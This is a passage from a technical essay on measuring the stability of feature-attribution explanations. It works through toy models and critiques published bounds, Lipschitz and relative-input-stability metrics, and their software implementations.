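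Sengupta and colleagues suggest either smoothing the model or measuring stability away from its jumps. Ju and colleagues suggest training the model to withstand adversarial inputs and excluding low-confidence predictions, where they expect the reasoning to be more random. These steps make a change in the model's reasoning less likely, so any remaining instability is better evidence against the explanation method. But researchers then test the method on a different model, or leave out the uncertain cases where people may most want an explanation.

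### Debugging a model and studying a phenomenon

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola anticipated part of this objection at the end of their 2018 paper, where they ask whether explanations should be robust when the model is not. They imagine an image classifier that relies on both the object in the picture and background noise. The object matters for every input, but the importance of the noisy pixels varies. They ask whether the explanation should include those pixels.

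"On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods" suggests that there is probably no absolute answer to whether an explanation should be steadier than its model, because it depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone debugging the model wants to trace its output back to everything that influenced it, so the explanation should include any noisy pixels that did. Someone who also wants to understand the phenomenon behind the data needs the explanation to focus on what the model uses consistently within a neighbourhood. For this second purpose, the paper says the explanation should be at least as robust as the model, and perhaps more so.

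The ripple model is a small version of the same problem, with x1 as the object and x2 as the noise. The exact gradient is more useful to someone debugging the model, because its reversal between the two points exposes the ripple. A single gradient may not be enough, because halfway between the points it is (1, 0), which suggests that x2 has no influence. The change in the explanation reveals the problem, so a measure that penalises this change would give better scores to methods that hide the problem.

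A scientist who wants to know what drives the outcome may prefer the trend across a wider range of inputs. Suppose we fit a linear function to the ripple model by least squares, weighting equally all inputs within 0.1 of the starting point in each feature. This resembles LIME without the random sampling. The coefficients are about (1, 0.024) at the first point and (1, −0.024) at the second. The local Lipschitz score at the first point is about 1.7, compared with 72 for the model's gradient. The fit gives x2 almost no weight, which is reasonable because x2 can shift the model's score very little.

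However, the scientist cannot tell from the fit whether the ripple is an artefact. If the real outcome oscillates with x2, the steadier explanation hides a real effect. Similarly, the kink model's slope triples at x = 1, which could be a quirk of training or a real threshold, such as the dose at which a drug becomes toxic. Stable explanations can also include artefacts. If every photograph of a horse in the training data has the same watermark, a classifier may consistently rely on the watermark, and a perfectly stable explanation will include it.

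### Whether robustness is evidence of real patterns

*Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* (Hancox-Li, 2020) develops the scientist's side of the argument, that robustness is desirable to the extent that we want explanations to reflect real patterns in the world. It draws on a tradition in the philosophy of science that treats a result as more credible when several partly independent methods lead to it. The shared result is unreliable only if all of the methods are wrong, whereas a single method fails if any of its steps fails.

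Hancox-Li finds it troubling that LIME and Shapley values can change sharply between neighbouring inputs, partly because measurements have finite precision. This concern is convincing because it assumes nothing about how the model works. A scientist who could measure x2 only to within 0.05 would not know whether the ripple model's gradient at the true value was (1, 1), (1, −1) or something in between, and would be wrong to draw conclusions about x2 from any of these gradients.

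Hancox-Li also doubts that such explanations capture how the model works, since we normally expect a model to process neighbouring inputs in similar ways, especially if they lead to the same output. Ju and colleagues reject this assumption. Hancox-Li adds that we cannot check against the model which of two conflicting explanations better describes its mechanics. For a gradient, we can at least check the input–output behaviour. In the ripple model, we can confirm both gradients by evaluating the model very close to each of the two points.

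Hancox-Li also argues that similar phenomena usually have similar explanations, except in chaotic systems, so an explanation that changes abruptly is less likely to reflect the world. That seems right, but it is as much a reason to distrust the model as to distrust the explanation method.

Hancox-Li partly disagrees with the 2018 paper about debugging. An accurate description of the model is enough to check that its calculations work as expected. Improving the model, by designing better features or deciding what data to collect, also requires knowing which patterns are real. For the ripple model, the gradient is enough to find the ripple, but deciding whether to remove it requires evidence from outside the model.

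Hancox-Li's notion of robustness is broader than stability under small input changes, because it also covers whether different models with similar accuracy lead to the same explanation. A perfect stability score doesn't guarantee that they do. Suppose two features are always equal in the data. The models f = x1 and f = x2 then make identical predictions on the data, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1) everywhere. Both gradients are perfectly stable, yet each assigns all the importance to a different feature. Hancox-Li cites a comparable finding for the COMPAS data on criminal defendants. Among almost equally accurate models, those that relied more on race relied less on criminal history.

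Explanations also serve the people whom a decision affects. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that lenders in the United States must explain a denial of credit with reasons that accurately reflect the basis of the model's decision. A lender may therefore owe two nearly identical applicants different reasons if the model treated them differently. Hancox-Li worries that applicants take an explanation as a justification and expect it to rest on a real pattern. If the basis for the model's decisions is erratic, no explanation can be both accurate and a good justification, and the lender needs a better model.

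Later authors still disagree about how much stability proves. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust interpretations should help researchers find causally faithful ones, though it concedes that stability could vary significantly with the criterion of faithfulness. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026), which studies explanations over time, is more cautious. It treats stability as a useful diagnostic but not as sufficient evidence of faithfulness, because an explanation may consistently pick out features that have little influence on the output.

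Stability and faithfulness do not always conflict. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that smoothing an explanation can drastically reduce its faithfulness, but is guaranteed to increase it under some assumptions. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) concludes that explanation methods should balance the two properties to suit the task, which is close to the 2018 paper's position.

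Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* that a claim of stability must name the explanation method or hold across several, just as a claim of statistical significance must name the test. Their evidence concerns how explanations of the same chest X-rays changed during training, not under small changes to the input. The ripple model supports a similar claim for input changes, since it scores 72 with the gradient and 1.7 with the linear fit. Both explanations are exact, so the difference comes from what they measure, not from error.

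Elangovan and Ting also recommend that, among equally accurate models, developers prefer those whose explanations are stable across methods. The objection from faithfulness is much weaker here, because a high instability score counts against the model. A faithful explanation that changes a lot is good evidence that the model is erratic.

### What a measure would have to do

When people use the score to judge the explanation, the measure needs to separate the movement that comes from the model from the movement that the explanation method adds. Let q(x) be the quantity that the explanation should give, such as the exact gradient, the exact Shapley values or the best linear fit over a stated range. The explanation's error at x is ‖φ(x) − q(x)‖. For any two inputs, the triangle inequality gives

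error at x + error at x′ ≥ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ − ‖q(x) − q(x′)‖.

A change in the explanation therefore proves an error only if it exceeds the change in q. If an estimate of the ripple model's gradient changes by 5 between the two points, while the exact gradient changes by 2, the errors at the two points add up to at least 3. Yeh and colleagues similarly prove that an explanation much more sensitive than its model must be unfaithful somewhere nearby.

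The inequality also holds with the two terms on the right swapped, so an explanation that moves less than q is also wrong. The vector (1, 0) does not move between the two points. Its errors as an estimate of the gradient add up to at least 2, but it is very close to the linear fit at both points.

A stability measure should therefore give the same score to any explanation that equals q at every input, whatever the model, and a worse score to an explanation that changes more than q does. If the measure is used to rank explanation methods, it also must not give a better score to an explanation that changes less than q, because a constant explanation could then rank above a correct one. The local Lipschitz estimate fails the first requirement, since the exact gradient scores 1 for one quadratic model and 100 for the other.

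The choice of q depends on the purpose of the person applying the criterion. Someone debugging a model might choose the gradient, while a scientist might choose a fit over a wide range. Requiring an explanation to be steadier than its model then means requiring a quantity that varies less. An explanation with a high Lipschitz score may be unsuitable for the scientist's purpose without being wrong.

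In practice, calculating q often takes too much computation. If we could calculate it everywhere, we could measure the error directly and would not need a stability score to detect it. A practical measure has to use something easier to observe in place of the change in q. The three relative measures divide by the change in the input, in a hidden layer or in the output. Checking that the label is unchanged is not enough, as we saw with the toy models. A faithful explanation will get a bad score if the substitute barely changes when q changes a lot, and an erratic method can get a good score if the substitute changes a lot when q does not.

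## What a model's smoothness implies for its explanations

Several theorems relate how much an explanation can change near an input to how much the model changes there. Most show that if the model is smooth in a suitable sense, certain explanation methods must be stable. The theorem by Yeh and colleagues in the previous section instead shows that an explanation with excess sensitivity is unfaithful.

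### Infidelity and excess sensitivity

Yeh and colleagues define infidelity for a random vector of changes I, drawn from a distribution that the user chooses. If we subtract I from x, the attribution φ(x) predicts that the output will fall by I·φ(x), the sum of each feature's change multiplied by its attribution. The actual fall is f(x) − f(x − I), so infidelity is

INFD(x) = E[(I·φ(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²],

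where E denotes the average over I. The best explanation depends on the distribution of I. If I changes one feature at a time by a vanishingly small amount, the gradient has the lowest infidelity. If I sets random groups of features to zero, with a particular weight for each group size, the best explanation multiplied by the input gives the Shapley values.

The theorem compares the sensitivity of the explanation's predictions with the model's. Let A(x) be the largest average change in I·φ when x moves by up to r. Let B(x) be the largest change in the model's output under the same moves, and B(x − I) the largest average change when the moves start from x − I instead. Then the infidelity at some point within r of x is at least

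((A(x) − B(x) − B(x − I)) / 2)².

This holds only if A(x) is larger than the sum of the two B terms, a condition the paper omits. For a linear model explained by its gradient, A is zero and the infidelity is zero everywhere, but squaring the negative difference would give a positive lower bound.

The proof uses the triangle inequality, as did the argument about q in the previous section. When x moves, the explanation's prediction changes by A on average, while the true effect of I changes by at most the sum of the B terms. The average errors at the two inputs must therefore add up to at least the difference, so at least one of them is half the difference or more, and squaring that half gives the bound.

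In the ripple model, f(x1, x2) = x1 + sin(100·x2)/100, the theorem applies even to the exact gradient. Suppose we start at (1, 0.2π) and move only x2, by up to 0.01π, and that I lowers x2 by 0.1π, or about 0.314. The move changes the gradient's second entry from 1 to −1, so A is about 0.63, while each B is only 0.01. The bound is about 0.093, close to the true maximum of 0.099. If I lowers x2 by 0.001 instead, A is only 0.002 and the theorem gives no bound. The gradient is unfaithful for large steps, but the theorem doesn't contradict its accuracy for small ones.

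Yeh and colleagues suggest approximating A by max-sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation within the radius. They prove that A is at most max-sensitivity times the average length of I. But a high max-sensitivity doesn't guarantee a large A, because the explanation may change only in entries where I is always zero. In the ripple model, for example, A is zero if I changes only x1.

### Smoothing an explanation

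If excess sensitivity implies infidelity, reducing that sensitivity might make an explanation more faithful. Yeh and colleagues study the smoothed explanation φₖ(x), a weighted average of φ at points around x. When φ is the gradient and the weights are Gaussian, φₖ is SmoothGrad.

The explanation φₖ at x is a weighted average of φ at the surrounding points, and its max-sensitivity at x is at most the same weighted average of φ's max-sensitivity at those points. If the weights depend only on a point's position relative to x, every point in the average moves by u when x does, so the average changes by no more than the average of the individual changes.

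Smoothing thus spreads out an abrupt change in the gradient, which lowers max-sensitivity at some points and raises it at others. With a radius of 0.1, the max-sensitivity of the kink model's gradient is 2 at x = 0.999, just below the kink, and 0 at x = 0.8. After smoothing with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2, these values become about 0.4 and 0.3.

Their second theorem concerns infidelity and uses two constants, each a worst case over all inputs. C₁ measures how much the true effect of I varies between x and its neighbours, relative to the error made by using the neighbours' explanations at x. C₂ compares the square of the neighbours' average error with the average of their squared errors. It is never above 1, and it is small when the errors have opposite signs and cancel. The theorem is

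INFD(φₖ, x) ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × (weighted average of INFD(φ, z) over the surrounding points z).

The proof averages the neighbours' explanations, which introduces C₂, and then replaces the true effect of I at x with its effect at each neighbour, which introduces C₁. If C₁ is 0.04 and C₂ is less than 0.6, smoothing is guaranteed to bring infidelity below the neighbourhood's average.

The paper states the theorem for C₁ up to 1/√2, about 0.71, but the denominator is positive only when C₁ is below 1/4. Above that, the formula gives a negative upper bound for a quantity that cannot be negative. Applying the triangle inequality to the root-mean-square errors fixes this. The denominator becomes (1 − √C₁)², and the theorem holds for every C₁ below 1.

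C₁ and C₂ are hard to determine for a real network, so the experiments are more informative about practice. On 50 MNIST digits, SmoothGrad reduced the gradient's average max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. The gains were smaller on colour photographs. For gradient times input on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, max-sensitivity stayed at 1.15 and infidelity fell from 15.99 to 13.94.

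Yeh and colleagues also varied the smoothing radius on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0. Sensitivity kept falling as the radius grew, but infidelity fell at first and then rose, so smoothing beyond a certain radius made the explanations more stable but less faithful.

### SmoothGrad as a linear fit

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* gives a stronger result for SmoothGrad with Gaussian noise. Its variant of LIME for continuous features, C-LIME, draws Gaussian points around x, weights them equally and fits an ordinary linear regression, without LIME's penalty for complexity. With unlimited samples and the same noise width σ, SmoothGrad and C-LIME both give

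cov(a, f(a)) / σ²,

where a is a random point drawn around x and the i-th entry is the covariance of feature i with the output. This is the standard formula for the regression's slopes. It also equals the average gradient by Stein's lemma, according to which the covariance between a Gaussian variable and a function of it is σ² times the function's average gradient.

When I is Gaussian with width σ, Yeh and colleagues' formula for the explanation that minimises infidelity gives the same vector. SmoothGrad is therefore the most faithful linear explanation for random changes of size σ, although it is an inaccurate estimate of the gradient at x for most curved models.

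The paper's stability theorem assumes that the gradient's length never exceeds some number G. It then concludes that SmoothGrad and C-LIME are Lipschitz with constant

L = G / (2σ).

For two inputs x and x′, SmoothGrad averages the same gradient function over two Gaussian distributions, one centred at x and the other at x′. If x and x′ are close relative to σ, the distributions overlap almost completely, so the averages can't differ much. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality to bound the total variation distance between the distributions.

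The stated constant is too small. Total variation distance is half the area between the two density curves, but the proof treats it as the whole area. For f(x) = |x|, G is 1 and SmoothGrad changes at a rate of about 0.8/σ at zero, which exceeds the claimed maximum of 0.5/σ. Calculating the area directly gives the correct constant, √(2/π)·G/σ, or about 0.8·G/σ, which f(x) = |x| attains. The main conclusion still holds because the constant is still finite, proportional to G and inversely proportional to σ.

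This bound on how fast the averaged gradient changes requires only a limit on the model's steepness, not on its curvature, which governs how fast the exact gradient changes. Doubling the noise width halves the bound.

The paper's experiments averaged over a wide neighbourhood of each input. On standardised features, the noise had a width of one standard deviation, while neighbouring inputs differed by about 0.1 in each feature. For a typical pair in the bankruptcy dataset, which has 15 features, the two noise distributions overlap by about 85%. With enough samples, explanations that share so much of their neighbourhood should be similar for almost any model with a bounded gradient. In the experiments, a few hundred samples made the differences between neighbouring explanations small.

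### Explanations that remove features

Steepness is also sufficient for methods that compare predictions with some of the features removed, and these need no smoothing. They include SHAP, occlusion and RISE, which averages the model's prediction over random masks that keep the feature in question. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, assume that the model is L-Lipschitz everywhere, so that |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖ for all inputs. If the method replaces removed features with fixed baseline values, or averages over their values in the whole dataset, they prove that

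‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ 2√d·L·‖x − x′‖

for Shapley values and for occlusion of one feature at a time, where d is the number of features. For RISE the factor is √d instead of 2√d.

The proof starts from the fact that removing the same features from x and x′ cannot move them further apart, so their partial predictions differ by at most L·‖x − x′‖. A Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between two partial predictions, with weights that sum to 1, so it changes by at most twice that amount. Combining d such values into one vector gives the factor √d.

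The bound is worse if the method fills in removed features with values that are likely given the remaining ones, because L becomes L + 2BM. Here B is the largest possible size of the model's output, and M limits how fast the distribution of the missing features changes with the known ones. For two standardised Gaussian features with a correlation of 0.99, M is about 5. If the output is a probability, B is 1, so the correlation adds about 10 to L. Correlations in the data may therefore make the explanation change quickly even if the model is smooth.

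Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, allow for a model that is smooth in most places but not all. They call a model probabilistically Lipschitz if, for two inputs x and x′ drawn at random from the data and no more than r apart,

Pr(|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖) ≥ 1 − α.

The corresponding property of an explanation method is its astuteness, the probability that ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ λ·‖x − x′‖ for such a pair. Astuteness measures how often this bound holds rather than the worst case, so a rare jump in the explanation hardly affects it.

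The constants match those of Lin and colleagues. For SHAP, astuteness is at least 1 − β when λ = 2√d·L. β is at least α because SHAP also evaluates the model on inputs with masked features, where the model may be less smooth. For methods that remove one feature at a time, the stated lower bound is 1 − α with the same λ. For RISE, Khan and colleagues prove the result only when α is zero, with λ = √d·L.

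The result for removing one feature at a time needs an assumption about masked inputs, although they write that it needs no further assumption. Suppose two features always lie between 1 and 2, and a model outputs 0 for all such inputs but sin(1000·x1) when x2 is set to zero. The model meets the smoothness condition with L = 0 and α = 0, so the theorem implies that the explanation is constant. But the attribution of x2 is −sin(1000·x1), which changes rapidly with x1.

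Khan and colleagues tested the bounds on seven datasets with four classifiers and three explanation methods, and the measured astuteness was above the predicted minimum in every case. They set r to the median distance between training points, so half of all pairs counted as close and the test was not limited to small changes. In a separate comparison, RISE had consistently lower astuteness than SHAP and CXPlain, a method that removes one feature at a time, although RISE has the smallest constant in the theorems. The theorems give only an upper limit on each method's instability, and we can't infer from that which method comes closest to its limit. They don't cover the version of LIME that sorts features into bins, since two inputs on either side of a bin's edge can get completely different explanations however smooth the model is.

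### What a bad score says about the model

Given an explanation's score, these bounds also limit how smooth the model can be. If exact Shapley values with a fixed baseline have a local Lipschitz score of S, the model's Lipschitz constant must be at least S/(2√d). For exact SmoothGrad, the length of the gradient must reach at least S·σ/0.8 somewhere. A sufficiently bad score therefore proves that the model is steep, but not that the explanation is wrong. For Shapley values, the inference is weak when there are many features. With 784 pixels, 2√d is 56, so a score of 56 shows only that the model's constant is at least 1. Neither inference holds for approximate explanations, because their scores may come from sampling noise.

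Experiments that change the model but hold the explanation method fixed support this reading. Lin and colleagues trained networks with increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and the Shapley values changed less under the same perturbations. Khan and colleagues got a similar result by limiting the Lipschitz constant of each layer during training. Some of the improvement may come from smaller attributions, because both measures use absolute differences.

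For gradient explanations, the model's curvature affects faithfulness as well as stability. If the Hessian norm is at most K throughout the relevant region, the gradient's infidelity is at most K²/4 times the average of ‖I‖⁴ (Yeh and colleagues give K²/2, which is valid but looser). Yeh and colleagues also compared an ordinary MNIST network with one trained to resist adversarial inputs, which tends to penalise both steepness and curvature. The gradient's max-sensitivity was 2.32 for the ordinary network and 0.21 for the adversarially trained one, and its infidelity was 2.42 and 0.36 respectively. Attributions rescaled to length 1 can differ by at most 2, so the 2.32 must come from attributions that weren't rescaled this way, and part of the difference in sensitivity may again be one of scale. Comparisons of infidelity between models are also uncertain, because it is measured in squared units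 of output.

The theorems do not show that a steep or curved model must have unstable explanations. The table gives exact local Lipschitz scores for the toy models, with each feature allowed to change by up to 0.1. The Shapley values use a baseline of zero.

| Model and starting point | Gradient | SmoothGrad, noise width 0.05 | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, c = 1, at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 |
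| Quadratic, c = 100, at 1 | 100 | 100 | 105 |
| Ripple, at (1, 0.2π) | about 72 | about 0.0003 | 1 |
| Kink, at 0.999 | 2,000 (limit) | about 16 | about 3 |

Smoothing has no effect on the quadratic models, so the factor of 100 between them remains. Their gradient is linear, and averaging a linear function symmetrically around a point gives its value at that point. For the ripple and kink models, the Shapley values are stable because the models are not very steep, and SmoothGrad is stable because it averages over the places where the gradient changes.

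### SmoothGrad on the ripple model

SmoothGrad leaves the first entry of the ripple model's gradient, (1, cos(100·x2)), at 1, since it is the same everywhere. With noise of width σ, the average of the second entry is

cos(100·x2) · exp(−(100σ)²/2).

For σ = 0.05, the second factor is exp(−12.5), or about 0.0000037. Neighbouring crests of the ripple are about 0.063 apart, so the noise covers several crests and troughs, which cancel. Between (1, 0.2π) and (1, 0.21π), the second attribution goes from 0.0000037 to −0.0000037 instead of from 1 to −1. The local Lipschitz ratio for this pair falls from about 64 to about 0.0002, although the model has not changed.

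That is the score with unlimited samples. With 200 samples, the second attribution has a random error of about 0.05, far larger than its true value. Two independent runs then typically differ by about 0.07, which gives a ratio of about 2 for the same pair. Reducing the random error to the size of the true value would take tens of billions of samples.

Whether the smoothed explanation is less faithful than the exact gradient depends on the size of the change it is meant to describe. For random Gaussian changes in x2 at the first point, the exact gradient's infidelity is about 24,000 times lower than SmoothGrad's when the changes have a width of 0.001. The two are equal at a width of about 0.012, and at 0.05 SmoothGrad's infidelity is about 50 times lower.

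Smoothing can also reveal the influence of a feature whose exact gradient is zero. Yeh and colleagues give an example of a function of two features, a and b, whose gradient alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in narrow bands. At (20, 11.9) the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), which suggests that b has no influence. But raising b to 15.9 raises the output to 18. Averaging the gradient over a very wide region gives about (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts the increase of 2.

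It is therefore more accurate to call SmoothGrad faithful at a coarser scale than unfaithful, provided the scale is stated. Someone who reads the ripple model's smoothed explanation as a gradient would wrongly conclude that a tiny change in x2 has no effect. The stability score doesn't reveal this mistake. Wider noise generally scores better, and the score gives no other basis for choosing a width, so a developer could keep widening the noise until inputs that the model treats very differently had almost the same explanation.

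*Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* presents a method that lets users set the balance between faithfulness and robustness. The method finds the explanation that minimises a weighted sum of its squared distance from the gradient (faithfulness) and the squared differences between explanations of similar inputs (robustness). For the ripple model, these two terms alone would leave the first attribution at 1 and shrink the second by a fraction that depends on the weights. The paper argues that adjusting SmoothGrad's noise controls the same trade-off less predictably. It also cites user studies in which people did better with faithful explanations when auditing a model for compliance, and with robust ones when answering "what if" questions.

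## Relative input stability

Agarwal and colleagues proposed the three relative measures as improvements on the local Lipschitz estimate. Relative input stability (RIS) is the closest to the original. It still divides the explanation's movement by the input's, but it turns both into percent changes:

RIS(x) = max ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ₚ / max(‖(x − x′) / x‖ₚ, ε_min).

The outer maximum runs over all x′ in the neighbourhood of x that have the same predicted label as x.

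Inside the bars, we divide each feature's change in attribution by its attribution at x, and each feature's change in value by its value at x. The bars denote the length of each resulting list of percent changes. The subscript p sets the kind of length, with p = 2 for Euclidean length and p = 1 for the sum of absolute values. Suppose an attribution goes from (0.5, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.2) while the input goes from (10, 4) to (10.1, 4). The explanation changes by 20% and the input by 1%, so the ratio is 20.

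The floor, ε_min, is a small positive constant that replaces the input's percent change whenever that change is smaller, which prevents division by zero when two inputs are nearly identical. Despite the measure's name, a higher score means a less stable explanation. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the maximum from 50 random neighbours per input. The other two relative measures have the same numerator but different denominators.

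### What percent changes repair

Agarwal and colleagues chose percent changes to compare explanation methods whose attributions have very different magnitudes. Neither multiplying every attribution by ten nor changing the input's units affects RIS. Switching an income from dollars to thousands of dollars can therefore no longer reverse the ranking of two methods.

Gradient times input on a linear model shows the improvement. Each attribution is a weight times a feature value, so it changes by the same percentage as the feature. If no weight or feature value is zero, the RIS is exactly 1 and no longer depends on the weights.

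With relative input stability, the score for the quadratic model f(x) = c·x²/2 no longer depends on c. The gradient is c·x, which changes by the same percentage as x, so the score is 1 for both c = 1 and c = 100.

For the ripple model, f(x1, x2) = x1 + sin(100·x2)/100, moving from (1, 0.2π) to (1, 0.21π) changes x2 by 5%. The gradient's second entry goes from 1 to −1, a change of 200%, and nothing else changes, so the ratio is 40. A slightly shorter step gives the maximum, about 46. In the kink model, moving from 0.999 to 1.002 changes the input by 0.3% and the gradient from 1 to 3, again a change of 200%, so the ratio is 666.

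All of these explanations are exact gradients, so a measure that detected errors would give them the same score. RIS removes the effect of scale but still counts every real change in the gradient against the explanation. The only thing it uses from the model is the predicted label, which stays the same in all three examples. For a model with one feature and a very small neighbourhood, the RIS of the exact gradient is

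|x| · |f″(x)| / |f′(x)|,

which is the size of the input times the normalised curvature from the first section. It describes the model and the input and contains no term for the explanation's error. Nor is 1 a special value, since the cubic f(x) = x³/3 scores 2 by this formula.

Percent changes also depend on which input counts as the original. If we start the kink model at 1.002 and move to 0.999, the gradient falls from 3 to 1, a change of only 67%, and the ratio is 223 instead of 666. The same pair of explanations therefore gets a score a third as high when the second input is treated as the original.

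### Input features at or near zero

Rescaling a feature doesn't affect its percent change, but moving its zero point does. A rise from 1 to 2 degrees Celsius is 100%, while the same rise in kelvins is about 0.4%. Adding 20π to x2 doesn't change the ripple model's output or gradient. If we start at x2 = 20.2π instead of 0.2π and take the same step, the gradient changes by the same amount, but the input's percent change is 101 times smaller, so the ratio rises from 40 to 4,040.

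This matters because people often standardise features before training a neural network, subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that its average value is zero. If the features are independent and normally distributed, about 4% of each one's values lie within 0.05 of zero, and with 20 features more than half of all inputs have at least one such value. Adding noise of about 0.05 to such a value can change it by several hundred percent.

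One such feature can dominate the denominator. Suppose x1 rises by 0.05 in the ripple model while x2 makes its usual move from 0.2π to 0.21π. The ratio is 28 if x1 starts at 1, but only 0.04 if x1 starts at 0.001, because the same rise is then a 5,000% change. The gradient changes in exactly the same way in both cases. Taking the maximum helps a little because it favours neighbours in which x1 barely moves. But among 50 random neighbours, with noise of standard deviation 0.05, the smallest change in x1 is typically about 0.0009, which is nearly 90% of the starting value of 0.001.

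The formula fails when an input feature is exactly zero. If the feature changes, its percent change is infinite, so the ratio is zero and the explanation looks perfectly stable. If the feature doesn't change, its percent change is 0/0, which is undefined. The floor prevents neither problem, because it only raises a denominator that is too small.

Binary features are often zero. Agarwal and colleagues used several datasets, including German Credit, whose 20 features expand to 60 columns when each category is coded as its own 0/1 column. Each original feature has at most one nonzero column, so at least 40 columns are zero for every applicant. Unless later preprocessing shifts these zeros, the formula as printed has no finite, positive value for any applicant. The paper reports scores for this dataset, so the authors must have handled the zeros in some way, but they do not state how, and they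 do not give values for p or the floor.

Their procedure for perturbing binary features is also unclear. They replaced each value with a random draw that equals 1 with probability 0.03, and they explain that this small probability leaves most values unchanged. That is true of zeros, but a feature that equals 1 would become 0 in 97% of draws, so most neighbours of an applicant would lose nearly all their categories. They may have meant that each value flips with probability 0.03, which would fit their explanation.

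### Attributions at or near zero

Small attributions have the opposite effect, because they inflate the numerator. In the earlier SmoothGrad example, the ripple model's second attribution goes from 0.0000037 to −0.0000037. Nobody using the explanation would notice a change of less than 0.00001, but it is a relative change of 200%. The ratio is therefore 40, the same as for the exact gradient, whose second entry changes by 2.

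An entry of exactly zero in the explanation is worse, because the numerator divides by it. Halfway between the two points, the ripple model's gradient is (1, 0), so any neighbour whose gradient has a nonzero second entry makes the numerator infinite. A feature that the model ignores has a gradient of zero at every input and contributes 0/0. The formula is therefore undefined for an explanation that correctly gives an irrelevant feature no weight.

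Sampling noise makes this problem common. With 200 samples, SmoothGrad's second attribution is almost entirely noise, with a typical size of 0.05. If it is 0.0005 at x, a typical value at x′ differs from it by about 10,000%. When the two attributions are independent and normally distributed around zero, their percent change has no finite mean, so the average RIS would not converge as more inputs are added.

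Adding a constant to the attributions can also lower an explanation method's score. If we add 99 to both entries of the ripple model's gradient, the result changes from (100, 100) to (100, 98), a change of 2%. The ratio falls from 40 to 0.4, even though the new attributions are badly wrong as gradients. RIS therefore depends on the zero point of the attributions, although not on their scale.

### How software calculates it

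Anyone who implements RIS has to decide what to do about zeros, and the available implementations differ. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, present a benchmark for explanation methods. Its authors include all seven authors of the paper that introduced RIS, but a later version of the benchmark paper prints a different formula:

RIS(x) = (‖x‖ₚ / ‖φ(x)‖ₚ) · max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ₚ / ‖x − x′‖ₚ.

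This version divides normwise, comparing the length of the whole change with the length of the whole vector. Its denominator has no floor, although the accompanying text still refers to a "max term" there that prevents division by zero. With Euclidean lengths, this version equals the local Lipschitz estimate, restricted to neighbours with the same label, multiplied by the length of the input and divided by the length of the explanation.

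The original paper also treats the two kinds of division as interchangeable. In a proof that relates RIS to the hidden-layer measure, it replaces ‖x − x′‖ with ‖x‖ times the length of the percent change. This is correct for normwise but not elementwise division. For the ripple pair, the distance is 0.031, while the product with elementwise division is 0.059.

Normwise division avoids most of the trouble with zeros, since it fails only if the entire input or the entire explanation is zero. However, it brings back part of the problem with units. Suppose an applicant earns 50,000 dollars and is 40 years old, and a neighbour differs only in being 44. The input changes by 0.008% normwise if income is in dollars, but by 6.2% if it is in thousands of dollars. Elementwise division gives 10% in both cases. Shapley values do not depend on the units, so switching from dollars to thousands would reduce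 their normwise ratio for this pair by a factor of about 780.

Quantus, a software library of evaluation measures for explanations, documents the elementwise formula. By default it uses 200 random neighbours with Gaussian noise and a floor of 0.000001, and it returns "not a number" if the prediction changes. Its documentation gives no value for p and no rule for individual features or attributions that equal zero. Quantus also has an option to use absolute attributions, which lowers the ripple pair's score from 40 to 0 because (1, −1) becomes (1, 1), but the maximum over the neighbourhood only falls from about 46 to 40.

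The library's developers warn about such differences in Quantus' *User guidelines*, which state that the original authors have not verified its implementations and that published definitions often leave out settings or come without code. The Quantus tutorial notes that the original authors provided no code examples for the relative measures. The guidelines also recommend first testing a measure on a random explanation to confirm that it behaves properly in the user's setting.

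A third implementation comes from DIDSR, a research division of the US Food and Drug Administration that works on medical imaging and software. DIDSR's *Source code for evaluator.consistency.RIS* sets a minimum of 0.00001 for every divisor and for the input's overall percent change. It accepts a value of p but always uses Euclidean length, and it returns the logarithm of the maximum.

Raising the divisors prevents infinite values but creates two other problems. A negative attribution is below 0.00001, so the code divides by 0.00001 instead. This is harmless for the heatmaps the code was designed for, which usually have no negative values, but not for gradients. The code also rescales each image so that its darkest pixel is exactly zero. If that pixel brightens by 0.1, it counts as a change of 1,000,000%, which can outweigh the changes in the rest of the image.

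The table applies the three division rules to the same pairs of explanations, before any logarithm and without rescaling the inputs.

| Explanation and move | Elementwise | Elementwise, divisors at least 0.00001 | Normwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic gradient, 1 → 1.01, either c | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kink gradient, 0.999 → 1.002 | 666 | 666 | 666 |
| Ripple gradient, (1, 0.2π) → (1, 0.21π) | 40 | 40 | 53 |
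| Ripple gradient, same pair reversed | 42 | 4.2 million | 54 |
| Ripple SmoothGrad, (1, 0.2π) → (1, 0.21π) | 40 | 15 | 0.0003 |

The rules give the same results on the one-feature models, apart from any negative values. On the ripple model, SmoothGrad and the exact gradient are equally stable under elementwise division, but SmoothGrad is more stable by a factor of nearly 200,000 under normwise division.

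The floor matters most for models whose gradient jumps. If the starting point of the kink model is close enough to 1, the input's percent change can be as small as we like, so the highest possible score is 2 divided by the floor, which is 2 million with the default floor in Quantus and 200,000 with the one in DIDSR's code.

By default, DIDSR's code also generates the neighbourhood by rotating the image instead of adding noise, and then compares the two heatmaps pixel by pixel. If the model recognises the object by the same parts after the rotation, a faithful heatmap should rotate too, but the comparison counts that rotation as instability.

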